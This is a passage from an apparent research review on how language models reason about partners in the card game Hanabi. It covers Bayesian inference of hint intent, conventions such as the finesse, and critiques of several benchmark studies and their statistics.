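Models also waste hint tokens on hints that tell a partner nothing new. Ramesh and colleagues saw this when they left the partners' knowledge out of the Watson prompt. Watson includes no list of earlier moves and no notes, so the models could not tell which hints a partner had already received. A person with no memory of the game would repeat hints too, so this result shows that the models needed the information but is not evidence that they failed to take the partner's perspective.

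GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often repeated hints even though the standard Watson and Sherlock prompts list what partners have learned. The moves alone do not show why. Either model may have overlooked the relevant line in the prompt, or read it without considering what the hint would add to the partner's knowledge. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask the model what the partner knew before asking it for a move. A wrong answer would suggest that the model had misread the prompt or confused its own view with the partner's. If the model answered correctly but still repeated the hint, that would suggest the error lay in how it chose the move.

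In Mycroft, bookkeeping failures can lead a model to repeat hints. Once a hint is missing from the model's notes, giving it again looks useful. The Mycroft instructions include a warning against giving the same player the same hint twice, but a model can follow this advice only if it remembers the first hint. Each repetition uses a token that the team could have used to share new information. Repeating a hint is sometimes worthwhile, though. For example, if the partner has drawn another red card since the first "red" hint, a second one reveals the new card's colour.

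### Belief drift in longer interactions

Language models also have trouble keeping beliefs consistent outside Hanabi, even when the prompt contains the full history. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models in repeated two-player games, a version of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. They estimated the models' beliefs both by asking for them and by training simple classifiers to read them from the network's internal activity. They compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, if one type of opponent chooses an action 80% of the time and another type 40%, seeing that action should double the odds in favour of the first type. For beliefs read from internal activity, the correlation between actual and prescribed changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 of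 the repeated games and by turn 3 of the other two. Over time, the models also tended to update too little on new evidence. In most comparisons, the internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones. If the same holds in Hanabi, the written records in Mycroft may understate what the models have worked out.

Other 2026 results differ on whether such drift continues. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models ran a series of experiments to find out which hypothesis was true, and their beliefs departed substantially from the correct ones after only a few experiments. Letting the models reason before answering narrowed the gap, in line with the advantage of reasoning models in Hanabi. In *From Drift to Coherence*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and the probabilities of the answers drifted at first and then became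 stable. But the models received no new evidence between answers. A Hanabi player receives some on almost every turn, so beliefs that stay stable during a game may be out of date.

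## Inferring why a partner gave a hint

A player with a perfect record of every hint still knows only what the hints literally say. To learn more, the player has to infer why the partner chose this hint and not another. Bayes' rule provides a way to calculate this, and the calculation shows which piece of information a language model usually lacks.

### Weighing the possible cards

Suppose the red stack is at 1, and Anna says "red" and points to one of Ben's cards. Ben sees no red cards except the 1 on the stack, so nine remain: two each of the 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Only a red 2 can be played next. If Ben considers only the literal content of the hint, the chance that this card is a 2 is two in nine, or 22%.

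Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out how a player should use a partner's choice as well. After the hint, the probability of each card is proportional to its literal probability times the chance that this partner would give this hint if the card were that one:

P(card | hint) ∝ P(card) × P(hint | card)

Ben might think there is a 0.8 chance that Anna would give this hint if the card were playable, and a 0.1 chance if it were not.

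| Ben's card | Copies he can't see | Chance that Anna gives the hint | Copies × chance | Probability after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.7% |
| Red 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 69.6% |
| Red 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.7% |
| Red 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.7% |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.3% |

The fourth column adds up to 2.3, so the chance that the card is playable is 1.6 divided by 2.3, or about 70%. Anna's choice has more than tripled that chance. The values 0.8 and 0.1 are invented for the example, but only their ratio matters, so Ben would get the same answer with 0.4 and 0.05.

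Hu and Foerster's full version covers whole histories of the game instead of single cards, and it evaluates the partner's choice from the partner's point of view. If Ben can see a red 2 in Anna's hand, only one red 2 is left for him to hold. But Anna can't see that card, so when Ben estimates how likely she was to say "red", he must not assume she took it into account.

### What the player must know about the partner

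The counting part of this calculation needs only the rules and the visible cards, but the chance that Anna would give the hint depends on how she chooses hints. If she ignored what Ben could play, the chance would be the same for every red card, and the probability of a red 2 would stay at 22%. Hu and Foerster derive the same result for a partner who moves at random. If she pointed to unplayable cards with a chance of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the probability of a red 2 would rise only to 36%.

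Wrong assumptions about a partner can be worse than none. For example, Anna might give this hint mainly to protect a 5, with probability 0.8 if Ben's card is the red 5 and 0.1 if it is any other red card. The chance that he holds a red 2 is then 12.5%, lower than if he had taken the hint literally. If he still assumes that she is pointing to a playable card, he will be 70% confident in a play that fails seven times out of eight.

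Specialised programs can learn how their partners behave by training with them. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a program that explicitly calculates a belief about which cards are in the hands. It first calculates a literal belief from public information, accounting for the fact that one copy of a card cannot be in two places. It then weights the possible hands by how well they explain the partner's moves, using samples of 3,000 hands during training and 20,000 in the final test games. To keep the calculation stable, the final belief combines 99% of this weighted belief with 1% of the literal one.

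Hu and Foerster train a neural network to pick up the relevant information from the course of the game instead of explicitly calculating each player's beliefs about the cards. If players act on such beliefs, each player also needs beliefs about the others' beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. A program has to try random moves while it learns, but these give its partner little information about the cards. During training, each program therefore receives both the move its partner made and the move the partner currently rates as best. After training, the programs stop making random moves, so the two are the same.

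A player with no experience of a partner can still reason about what a sensible person would do. The rational speech acts framework, from research on implied meaning in language, formalises this reasoning. The listener imagines someone who takes every message literally, then a speaker who chooses messages with that literal listener in mind, and infers from the message what the speaker must have meant. *The Convention Gap* likens its own calculation of literal probabilities to the literal listener. Using this approach, Ben would ask whether "red" was a better choice than "2" if Anna wanted him to play a red 2.

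A language model has to do something similar, because nobody tells it how often its partner points to playable cards. The Sherlock prompt of Ramesh and colleagues draws on Bayesian inference, but its calculation stops after counting the unseen cards and doesn't include an estimate of how likely the partner was to give the hint. A model that followed only these instructions would leave Ben's card at 22%.

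### How much people infer

People learn more from a hint than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* covers 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content alone. These players probably use more conventions than most, since the website's community publishes a system of them.

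The paper proves that this difference would approach zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player relies only on what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A large difference in fair games without outside information therefore means that the partners' choices did carry additional information. It doesn't prove that the players worked out why a hint was given, because someone who always plays the card a partner points to, without thinking about the partner, will also do better than the literal prediction if the partner usually points to playable cards.

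Such a simple habit probably doesn't explain all of the human advantage. On 5% of plays, people chose a card that no hint had pointed to, and they beat the literal prediction by 46 percentage points. People also did better than a player who always picks the card with the lowest literal chance of failure. Their cards failed 5.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for that player's cards on the same turns.

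The advantage also depends on the partner, as we would expect from Bayes' rule. In a separate set of games, people played with one of three programs. The cards they played had similar literal chances of failure with all three, between 38% and 41%. People beat the literal prediction by up to 24.1 points with the two programs that choose hints by reasoning about intent, but by only 6.2 points with the third, which doesn't.

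These comparisons cover people and specialised programs but not language models. Researchers could make the same calculation for language models using a dataset from Ramesh and colleagues, which contains the exact prompts and responses from their games.

### Asking models what a hint meant

Liang and colleagues test language models more directly, using what the hinter and the receiver write about a hint. After the game, another language model, which the researchers do not name, scores from 0 to 10 how well the receiver's interpretation matches the hinter's reason (first-order) and how well the hinter predicted that interpretation (second-order).

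Each of the 14 models, five of them reasoning models, played 30 to 50 games in teams of five copies of itself. The prompt contains the rules, the visible cards, the tokens and lives, and the last ten moves. Its rules give each of the five players five cards, one more than the standard rules do. A player who has just received a hint also gets a reminder of it and an instruction to work out why the partner gave it before choosing a move.

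The table shows seven of the 14 models, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Reasoning model | First-order score | Second-order score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 87.1 | 68.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 83.8 | 72.5 | 28.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 84.5 | 59.7 | 28.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 85.2 | 58.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 72.6 | 54.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 |
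| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 62.0 | 20.7 | 3.5 |

(The game scores are low compared with other benchmarks, for reasons discussed in the section on scores.)

Every model's first-order score was higher than its second-order score, by 21 points on average. The difference ranged from 11 points for GPT-4.1 to 41 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning models did somewhat better on both measures, averaging 83 on first-order and 62 on second-order, compared with 77 and 56 for non-reasoning models. Much of the second-order gap between the two groups comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. Without it, the non-reasoning models average 61. The two groups differed much more in the game itself, where reasoning models averaged 25 points and the others 12.

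Liang and colleagues conclude that models are generally good at working out why a partner gave a hint but much worse at predicting how a partner will interpret one, and that inferring intent matters more for cooperation. Both conclusions depend on what the judge's scores measure.

### What the agreement scores measure

All five players are copies of one model, so a high first-order score means that the model agrees with itself. Sharing a model removes the hardest part of applying Bayes' rule, which is estimating when the partner would give a particular hint. The receiver can work this out from when it would give the hint itself, because the hinter has the same habits. With a different partner, that estimate could be wrong. To measure how well a model infers another mind's reasons, researchers would have to compare its interpretation with a reason written by a different model or a person.

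The stated reason may also not be what led to the hint. The required answer format puts the move before the reason or interpretation. Although the models write out a chain of thought first, the final statement may still be a justification made up to suit the move. Ramesh and colleagues found in their own games that models sometimes rated another move higher than the one they chose, and that non-reasoning models did so more often. A model's written assessment of its options is therefore an unreliable guide to how it decides.

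A vague interpretation could also score well. Many hints in Hanabi point to a playable card, so a receiver who always wrote "My partner wants me to play this card" would often agree with the stated reason. Liang and colleagues do not report how such a fixed answer would score. They could estimate this by having the judge compare each interpretation with the reason for a different hint. If the scores remained high, the interpretations would contain little specific to the hint.

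Language models use fixed rules of this kind in other tests of implied meaning. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how they interpret sentences with "if". "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" usually implies that you won't be paid otherwise, but "If you're hungry, there's soup in the fridge" doesn't imply that the soup is there only when you're hungry. Some models read "only if" into every such sentence, so they seemed to understand what speakers imply until they were tested on the second kind. Many others gave only the literal meaning. The equivalent test in Hanabi would use hints meant to protect a card, where "play it" is the wrong interpretation.

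The scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model interpreted only the hints in its own games. Weak teams tend to lose their lives early, so they are scored on hints from the start of the game, when a hint such as "1" is easy to understand. Stronger teams reach later stages, where a hint may be meant to protect a card or to set up a play for another partner. This difference may raise the weaker models' first-order scores.

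Every model's second-order score was lower than its first-order score. Suppose Anna simply repeated her reason as her prediction, on the assumption that Ben would understand her. The judge would then compare the same two statements for both scores, so the two scores should be about equal. On average, then, the models would have done better to assume that their partner would understand them.

The models may be bad at predicting what a copy of themselves will think, but the prompt also makes the task harder than it needs to be. In the published example, it lists the cards in each partner's hand but not what the partner already knows about them. The hinter has to reconstruct this from the last ten moves, which cover only two turns per player. The hinter and the partner may also have interpreted the question differently. If Anna predicts "He will know that his card is red" and Ben writes "She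 wants me to play my card", the judge may find little agreement even though both are right.

### Does interpretation matter more than prediction?

Liang and colleagues' second conclusion is that a team's success depends more on how accurately receivers interpret hints than on how well hinters predict those interpretations. They base this on correlations with the game score, which they report as 0.76 for first-order scores and 0.58 for second-order scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

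Both correlations can be reproduced from the published averages for the 14 models, so each data point is one model. With only 14 data points, the estimates are imprecise, no matter how many hints and games each average covers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and from about 0.07 to 0.85 for the second. These intervals overlap for most of their length, but Williams's test is a better check because it accounts for both correlations using the same models and game scores. It gives a p-value of about 0.11, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

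The order of the two correlations also reverses when weaker and stronger models are considered separately. Six models scored between 3 and 8 points in the game, and the other eight scored between 19 and 30. The second-order score correlates more strongly with the game score than the first-order score does, both among the six weaker models (0.85 compared with 0.79) and among the eight stronger ones (0.76 compared with 0.60). These groups are too small to show that prediction matters more, but they don't support the opposite claim either. The first-order score is better mainly for separating the weaker group from the stronger one.

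General ability could explain that. A more capable model is likely to follow the answer format better, count cards more accurately, know more about Hanabi strategy and write clearer statements for the judge. It would score well on everything, even if interpreting hints contributed little to its results. The first-order and second-order scores correlate with each other at 0.84, as we would expect if both largely reflect the same ability.

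A model that interprets hints well does not necessarily play well. Llama 3.3 70B scored nine points higher than Qwen3-30B on the first-order measure and 15 points higher on the second-order measure, yet Qwen3-30B scored almost three times as high in the game. A model may understand a hint and then make a poor move, or give clear hints about cards that don't matter.

The two skills are also hard to separate in this test. Whether Ben understands Anna's hint depends partly on whether she chose one he could understand, which required her to think about how he would take it. Good prediction by the hinter can therefore raise the receiver's first-order score. Researchers could learn more by changing one skill at a time, for example by replacing the receiver's interpretation with the hinter's stated reason in some games and measuring how much the game score rises. They could also check, in the games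 they already have, whether a given model gets a higher game score when it interprets hints better.

### An agent that reads the history

Ramesh and colleagues found that a single model often failed to anticipate what its partners would do, so they tried to improve this kind of inference by giving it to a separate agent. In their "mixture of agents", five copies of a model consider each turn in different roles, and a sixth reads their responses and chooses the move. One of the five, the history agent, looks at earlier moves and tries to work out what the other players intended. This at least gives the model the information about timing that the ordinary Watson and Sherlock prompts leave out.

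In the Watson version, the history agent saw the last ten moves. Its instructions were to look for patterns, infer the players' possible intentions and keep its insights brief. It produced only generic remarks, and the agent that made the final choice ignored them.

For the Sherlock version, the researchers supplied the full history and wrote more specific instructions. The history agent had to consider why a partner hinted to one player rather than another, or about one card rather than the one beside it. The prompt also included two examples, under the heading "Speculations", to encourage bolder inferences.

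In the first example, the yellow stack is at 3. A partner tells the player about a yellow card, although another teammate also holds one. According to the example, the player's card can only be a 2 or a 4 because a yellow 1 and a yellow 3 have been discarded. Since a 2 would not score, the hint "strongly implies" a playable 4. But these discards don't rule out the yellow 5. Unless the player can see that card elsewhere, the partner may be pointing it out to protect it. If so, a player who followed the example would play the only yellow 5 too early, losing a life and the last point in that stack.

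The second example draws a conclusion from the lack of a hint. A partner did not point to the player's rightmost card, so the partner probably believes that it isn't a playable red 2. This reasoning can be sound, but its strength depends on what else the partner could have done. Suppose a card has a 20% chance of being playable, and the partner would point to it 80% of the time if it were playable and 10% of the time if it weren't. The lack of a hint then lowers the chance that the card is playable from 20% to 5%. In a team of five, the partner has three other hands to think about, so they may be less likely to point to this card. If they would point to it 20% of the time when it is playable and 5% when it isn't, the lack of a hint lowers the chance only to 17%. When the team has no hint tokens, the player learns nothing from the lack of a hint.

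The prompt tells the history agent to back up its speculations with probabilities, but it gives the same counting steps as the Sherlock prompt. The agent therefore has to infer intentions without a way to judge how strong those inferences are. In terms of Ben's example, the first version of the agent left the chance of a red 2 near 22%, and the second was liable to treat a red 2 as nearly certain.

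The effect was greatest in two-player games. One game ended with 23 points, well above the averages of the best models, while a few others ended below 10. Ramesh and colleagues attributed this spread to the history agent's speculation and removed the agent from two-player games. They do not report a comparison of the same deals with and without it. They kept the agent for larger teams. With five players, the mixture of agents scored about one point higher than a method that samples five responses to the same prompt and picks the best. The history agent or any of the other roles may have contributed to that gain.

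The examples may have been poorly suited to two-player games. The published prompt is for five players, and much of its advice concerns why a partner gave a hint to one teammate rather than another. In a two-player game, a player can only give hints to one person, so the choice of recipient carries no information. If the researchers used the same examples for two-player games, they were encouraging the agent to look for meaning in a choice its partner didn't have.

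## Giving hints that mean more than they say

The player who gives a hint has the reverse problem. Anna has to predict how Ben will interpret each hint she could give and what he will then do.

### Choosing between hints

The value of a hint is the average value of the positions it could lead to, weighted by how likely Ben is to make each move after hearing it:

value(hint) = Σ P(Ben's move | hint) × value(position after that move)

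For example, suppose the red stack is at 1 and the other stacks are empty. Ben has had no hints and is about to discard his rightmost card, a red 3. The other red 3 is already in the discard pile. If the team loses this one too, the red stack can never pass 2, which lowers the maximum score by three points. Ben has no other red cards or 3s.

| Anna's move | What Ben is likely to conclude | What he does | Result |
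|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | The card is a red 2, and she wants me to play it | Plays it | The team loses a life and the last red 3 |
| "3" | No 3 is playable yet, so she wants me to keep it | Keeps it | The red 3 is safe |
| Anything else | My rightmost card doesn't matter | Discards it | The team loses the last red 3 |

Taken literally, "red" and "3" are about equally informative, since each leaves five possible identities for the card. But if there is a 70% chance that Ben plays the card after "red", the team loses an average of 2.1 points by giving that hint, and usually a life as well. "3" is safer because Ben can see that no stack has reached 2, and Anna knows he can see it.

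If the blue stack were at 2, the hint "3" would be risky too, because Ben might take the card for a blue 3 and play it. With either hint, Anna would have to rely on Ben to guess whether she wanted him to play the card or keep it.

### Play hints, save hints and silence

Players can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing on what each type of hint means. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, describe a rule that experienced players often use, in which a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "save this card". The reverse rule works equally well, as long as everyone follows the same one. If Anna says "3" to tell Ben to save a card, but Ben follows the reverse rule, he will play it. Certain knowledge overrides both rules. For instance, when all the stacks are empty, Ben can safely play any card he knows is a 1.

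Players can also agree on which card they will discard next. According to *Hanabi Beginners Guide to the Beginners Guide*, most players on hanab.live discard the rightmost card that no hint has touched, which they call the chop. They add new cards on the left, whereas the Mycroft instructions add them on the right. They treat each hint as being about one card, even if it touches several, and work out which one by first checking whether the hint touched the chop. In *Post changes in the Hanabi forum before editing*, a discussion page on the game website Board Game Arena, an editor suggests listing save hints before play hints because they take priority when interpreting a hint, and mentions recently meeting players who didn't know this.

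Once players agree on the chop, silence also has a meaning. If Ben's chop card is valuable and Anna has a token, he will expect her to warn him. If she does something else, he can discard the card with more confidence. So before Anna uses her turn for anything else, she has to predict what Ben will infer from her silence.

A discard can also be a signal. Suppose everyone knows that Anna holds a playable red 2, and she discards it. She has given up a guaranteed point, which makes sense if Ben holds the other red 2 and she wants him to play it. The *Summary / Cheat Sheet* of the H-Group, an online group of players that formed in 2016, lists several conventions for telling a player to keep the chop card without touching it with a hint.

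### A three-player finesse

In a finesse, the player who gives the hint has to predict how two people will react. Suppose Alice, Bob and Cathy take turns in that order. All the stacks are empty, and nobody has received a hint. Cathy's only red card is a red 2, and Bob's leftmost card is a red 1. Alice could use one token to point out Bob's card and another to point out Cathy's. Instead, she tries to get both cards played with one token by telling Cathy which card is red.

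Cathy would normally take this hint to mean that she holds a red 1. Bob can see that she holds a red 2 and that playing it now would cost a life. He assumes that Alice has seen this too and has a reason for the hint. It makes sense if he holds a red 1 and can play it before Cathy's turn. He plays his leftmost card without ever having received a hint about it. Cathy then asks herself why he took that risk. He must have seen that her card needed a red 1 beneath it, so it is the red 2, and she plays it. (It could be a red 3 if Bob also held a red 2, but she can see his hand.)

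| Player | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob and Cathy don't know that they hold a red 1 and a red 2 | First-order |
| Alice | Bob will think that I want him to play a red 1 | Second-order |
| Bob | Cathy knows only that her card is red | First-order |
| Bob | Cathy will think that Alice is pointing out a red 1 | Second-order |
| Bob | Alice wants me to play a red 1 | First-order |
| Bob | The red 1 is my leftmost card | Convention |
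| Cathy | Bob thought that Alice wanted him to play a red 1 | Second-order |

Alice's second step involves more levels of reasoning than the table shows, because what Bob thinks she wants depends on what he expects Cathy to think. Players who have agreed to use finesses can skip most of this reasoning. Bob only has to notice that Alice has hinted at a card that is one step from being playable.

Alice's choice of "red" over "2" also matters. If she had said "2", Cathy would have known that she couldn't play the card yet, because all the stacks were empty, and Bob would have had no mistake to prevent.

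Bob risks a lot if he misunderstands the hint. He can see ten cards, none of them a red 1, so three of the 40 cards he can't see are red 1s. Before the hint, the chance that his leftmost card is one of them is 7.5%. Suppose Alice would give this hint half the time if it were a red 1, and only 1% of the time if it weren't. The hint raises the chance to 80%. If she points to unplayable red cards 10% of the time, perhaps because she sometimes wants Bob to save them, the chance rises only to 29%. Bob therefore needs to know that Alice rarely gives this hint when the card isn't playable.

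Bob also needs to know which card to play, and his reasoning about Alice and Cathy doesn't tell him. Bard and colleagues suggest a predictable position, such as the newest card. In a *Hanabi* forum guide, beroberokun likewise writes that the newest card, on the far left, is often the one to play in a finesse. Under the H-Group's fuller rule, Bob should first play any hinted cards that could be the missing one, from left to right, and only then the cards without hints. Alice therefore has to check Bob's hinted cards before she gives the hint. If an earlier hint had told Bob that another of his cards was red, and that card was a red 4, he would play it and lose a life.

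People can sometimes find this kind of play without a written system. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls casual games at a summer maths camp that involved little strategy but some form of finesse. Others find it harder, and one player in the forum thread *Hanabi Clues for Begining Players* agrees that there is a large gap between beginners' play and the finesse.

### Six test scenarios

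*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated language models on a finesse and five other short scenarios, each designed to test one skill. The accuracies below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Scenario | Expected answer | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a redundant hint | Hint a rank | First-order | 100% |
| Save a critical card | Hint to save it | First-order | 100% |
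| Trust a hint | Play the hinted card | First-order | 100% |
| Infer from silence | Discard a card without hints | First-order | 100% |
| Finesse | Wait | Second-order | About 20% |
| Update beliefs after a move | Play the newly playable card | First-order | 100% |

These results come from 120 trials with four versions of the prompt. One version had no belief graph, which is an explicit record of what each player knows and what each thinks the others know. The others had a correct, outdated or false graph. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. If the researchers divided the trials evenly among the six scenarios, the finesse result represents about four correct answers out of 20. They also report an overall average of about 80%, but if accuracy on the other five scenarios was 100%, the average would be at least 83%. Accuracy on those five may therefore have been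 slightly lower than reported, but the finesse was clearly harder.

A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, showed a similar gap. Without a belief graph, it answered correctly in 2 of 20 finesse trials and 18 of 20 trials on saving a critical card. Qwen3-235B, which the researchers tested without a chain of thought, never solved the finesse.

It is unclear how well Llama 3.1 70B does on the finesse without help. One table lists its accuracy as 100% in 20 trials without a shortlist of recommended moves, while another lists 60% in ten trials without a belief graph. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008). The prompts in the first set of trials may have included the belief graph as text, in which case only the 60% is an unaided score. But in another comparison, the model scored 86.7% across all six scenarios without the shortlist. If it got the other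 five right every time, it solved the finesse in only about 20% of trials.

### What "wait" means and what the finesse scenario measures

Hanabi players cannot pass, so if Cathy's turn came before Bob's, she might have to delay playing her red 2, but she would still have to give a hint, discard or play a different card. Sun and colleagues don't define "wait", and their shortlists rank it separately from "discard". "Wait" could mean giving a hint, or any move that doesn't play the hinted card. It is the only expected answer in the six scenarios that doesn't correspond to a type of move, so the finesse scenario differs from the other five in more than its use of second-order reasoning.

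In the published examples, the model is in Cathy's position. Alice has hinted that one of its cards is green, and the model has to infer that the card isn't playable yet. These examples test whether a model can recognise a finesse, but not whether it can set one up, as Alice does, or play an unhinted card in response, as Bob does.

A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. In one example that the researchers mark as correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded that its card was probably a green 3 and that "Alice's hint is consistent with her holding G2" (a green 2). If "her" refers to Alice, this is wrong, because Alice can't see her own cards and couldn't have based a hint on them. The green 2 would have to be in another player's hand.

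Repeating a single scenario 20 times gives a better estimate of how a model handles that position, but not of how it handles other finesses or other problems that need second-order reasoning. A model could also get the expected results by following a simple habit. If it played every hinted card, it would pass the test of trusting a hint and fail the finesse, regardless of what it understood about its partners. If it was reluctant to play hinted cards, it would pass the finesse. Sun and colleagues designed a control scenario with no finesse, which could expose that reluctance, but they give no accuracy for it in their tables.

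The labels are also debatable. Saving a critical card counts as first-order, but to save Ben's red 3, Anna had to predict what he would think she meant. If the scoring accepts any hint that touches the card, the scenario doesn't test that prediction. The lower second-order scores in *LLM-Hanabi* also suggest that models are worse at such predictions, though those scores have problems too. A stronger test would put models in all three roles in many different finesses. It would pair each finesse with a game position that differs in one fact, such as whether Bob holds the red 1, and ask for a legal move.

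### Do models know and use human conventions?

The H-Group publishes its conventions online, so language models may have learned them from their training data. The group's introduction, *The Beginner's Guide*, takes about an hour to read, and its *Learning Path* teaches further conventions. The group warns that newcomers who don't know what basic hints mean will be lost. The basic conventions are precise enough for a program to follow. *Raikan*, a program that plays on hanab.live by H-Group rules, plays at roughly the level of an "experienced beginner", according to its documentation.

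Ramesh and colleagues' Watson and Sherlock prompts don't include the finesse or any other named human convention, so a model would have to think of using one itself. The prompts also don't state that the model's partners are copies of itself, so even a model that knew about finesses would have no particular reason to expect its partner to respond to one.

Using only simple hints with an unfamiliar partner can be good judgement, and a careful human player might do so too. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* says that players on the site have no single agreed strategy, and that a game in which people follow different ones is "doomed to fail". The H-Group keeps to its basic conventions when playing with newcomers.

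Models seem to apply some simple conventions without being told to. In a response that Sun and colleagues published, Llama 3.1 70B calls a green hint "a direct play signal" and plays the card. Players often read colour hints this way, although it is wrong in that scenario. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ramesh and colleagues tested systematically whether models know the H-Group's rules. Researchers could do this by asking a model to explain a rule and then giving it a position in which the rule applies, once without mentioning conventions and once with a statement that everyone follows the H-Group's. A model that succeeded only with the statement would know the convention but not assume that its partners use it, while one that could explain the rule but failed even with the statement would be unable to apply it.

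### Supplying conventions in full games

Sun and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Flash play full games with conventions added to the prompt. They take the results as evidence that conventions help more than anything else they tried.

| Prompt | Games | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a transcript of the game | 12 | 2.8 |
| No transcript | 18 | 4.2 |
| No transcript, plus strategy advice | 5 | 3.2 |
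| No transcript, plus conventions | 5 | 6.4 |
| No transcript, plus conventions and tracking of partners' knowledge | 12 | 3.9 |

The researchers emphasise that the average rose from 2.8 to 6.4 (p = 0.003). But the prompt with conventions also leaves out the transcript, and removing the transcript alone raises the average to 4.2. The conventions therefore account for at most 2.2 points of the increase.

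Even that is probably too high, because the score of 6.4 comes from only five games with the best set of conventions the researchers found. The best of several small samples tends to look better than it is. A related set averaged only 3.9 over 12 games when used with a different model configuration and with tracking of partners' knowledge, slightly below the prompt with no conventions. The average over all 17 games with conventions is 4.6. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gain depends on the exact design and that five games are too few. They suggest that the extra tracking made the prompt too complex, but this is a guess because they changed several things at once.

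The conventions are unpublished, so other researchers can't tell whether they included the finesse or whether the models followed them. A higher score could also come from practical advice within the conventions, such as which card to discard. To test this, researchers could give the conventions to only one player. That player could still benefit from the practical advice, but a shared code should help much less if the partner doesn't know it.

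### Choosing a convention with a sentence

Hu and Sadigh showed that a short instruction can determine which convention an agent uses. Their method, instructRL, uses a language model to guide the training of a specialised agent, but the language model itself never plays.

The researchers first demonstrated the problem in a small game. Alice can see which of five balls carry a reward, and she names a number from 1 to 5. Bob cannot see the rewards and has to pick a ball or end the game. Any code connecting Alice's numbers to Bob's choices can earn the maximum reward, and ordinary training produced codes that a person would find arbitrary. They then trained Bob with the sentence "I should select the same number as my partner". In all ten training runs, he learned to pick the ball that Alice named and to stop when she repeated a number.

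In Hanabi, they wrote one instruction for the rule that colour hints mean "play" and another for the rule that rank hints do. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each possible move followed the instruction, given only the partner's last move. They converted its yes-or-no answers into a probability for each move, p, and trained an agent to choose the move with the highest value of

Q + λ log p

Here Q is the agent's estimate of the future score after a move, and λ is the weight given to the instruction. The researchers reduced λ during training, so the instruction steered the agent towards one convention mainly early on, while the agent learned to play well from the game score.

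Both versions scored well in self-play, averaging 23.8 with the colour rule and 23.9 with the rank rule, compared with 24.0 for an agent trained without an instruction. The instruction therefore changed the agents' conventions while barely lowering their scores.

Ten people then each played one game with the uninstructed agent, one with an instructed agent whose rule they didn't know, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its rule.

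| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, rule unknown to the player | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, rule known to the player | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because lost games count as 0. Knowing the rule seems to have helped mainly by preventing the misunderstandings that made the team lose all its lives. With only ten games per row, the averages are imprecise, but the difference between 7.8 and 18.7 is large.

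The instruction helped much less when it was added after training. When Hu and Sadigh added GPT-3.5's answers to an agent that had trained without them, its average score rose only from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank-rule agent and from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour-rule agent. A language model can read a new rule in its prompt and may adapt more easily, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### A failure of theory of mind or a lack of agreement?

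The people in this experiment presumably had normal theory of mind, yet they lost six games out of ten when they didn't know their partner's rule, and one out of ten once they knew it. A team can therefore do badly because its members have never agreed on what their hints mean, even if they can reason about each other. A language model's low score could have the same cause.

This explanation doesn't cover all the errors. No convention would have corrected Qwen3-4B's belief that its partner could see their own cards, so that was a clear failure of theory of mind.

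The finesse requires both reasoning and agreement. Bob can infer from Alice's hint that he holds a red 1, but he needs a convention to know where it is. He also needs some confidence that Alice uses finesses, because a blind play is a mistake if she is a beginner who points to red cards at random. Players can sometimes reach an agreement by reasoning alone, because the newest card stands out and Alice might expect Bob to notice that. But other choices, such as whether colour or rank means "play", have no obvious answer.

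Sun and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on their finesse scenario to limited second-order reasoning. They do not publish the full scenario, so readers cannot check whether the model was told that its team used finesses. If it wasn't, playing the hinted card would be a reasonable response to an ordinary colour hint. Even copies of the same model may not share a convention, because one may treat a hint as a finesse while another treats it as an instruction to play.

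## From a correct belief to a correct move

A player can understand a hint and still choose a bad move. Suppose Ben understands Anna's hint and knows that he holds a playable red 2. He may still use a token on a hint nobody needs instead of playing the card. Language models also sometimes describe a situation correctly and then choose a bad move, so a low Hanabi score may reflect poor choices as well as mistaken beliefs.

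### Literal and functional theory of mind

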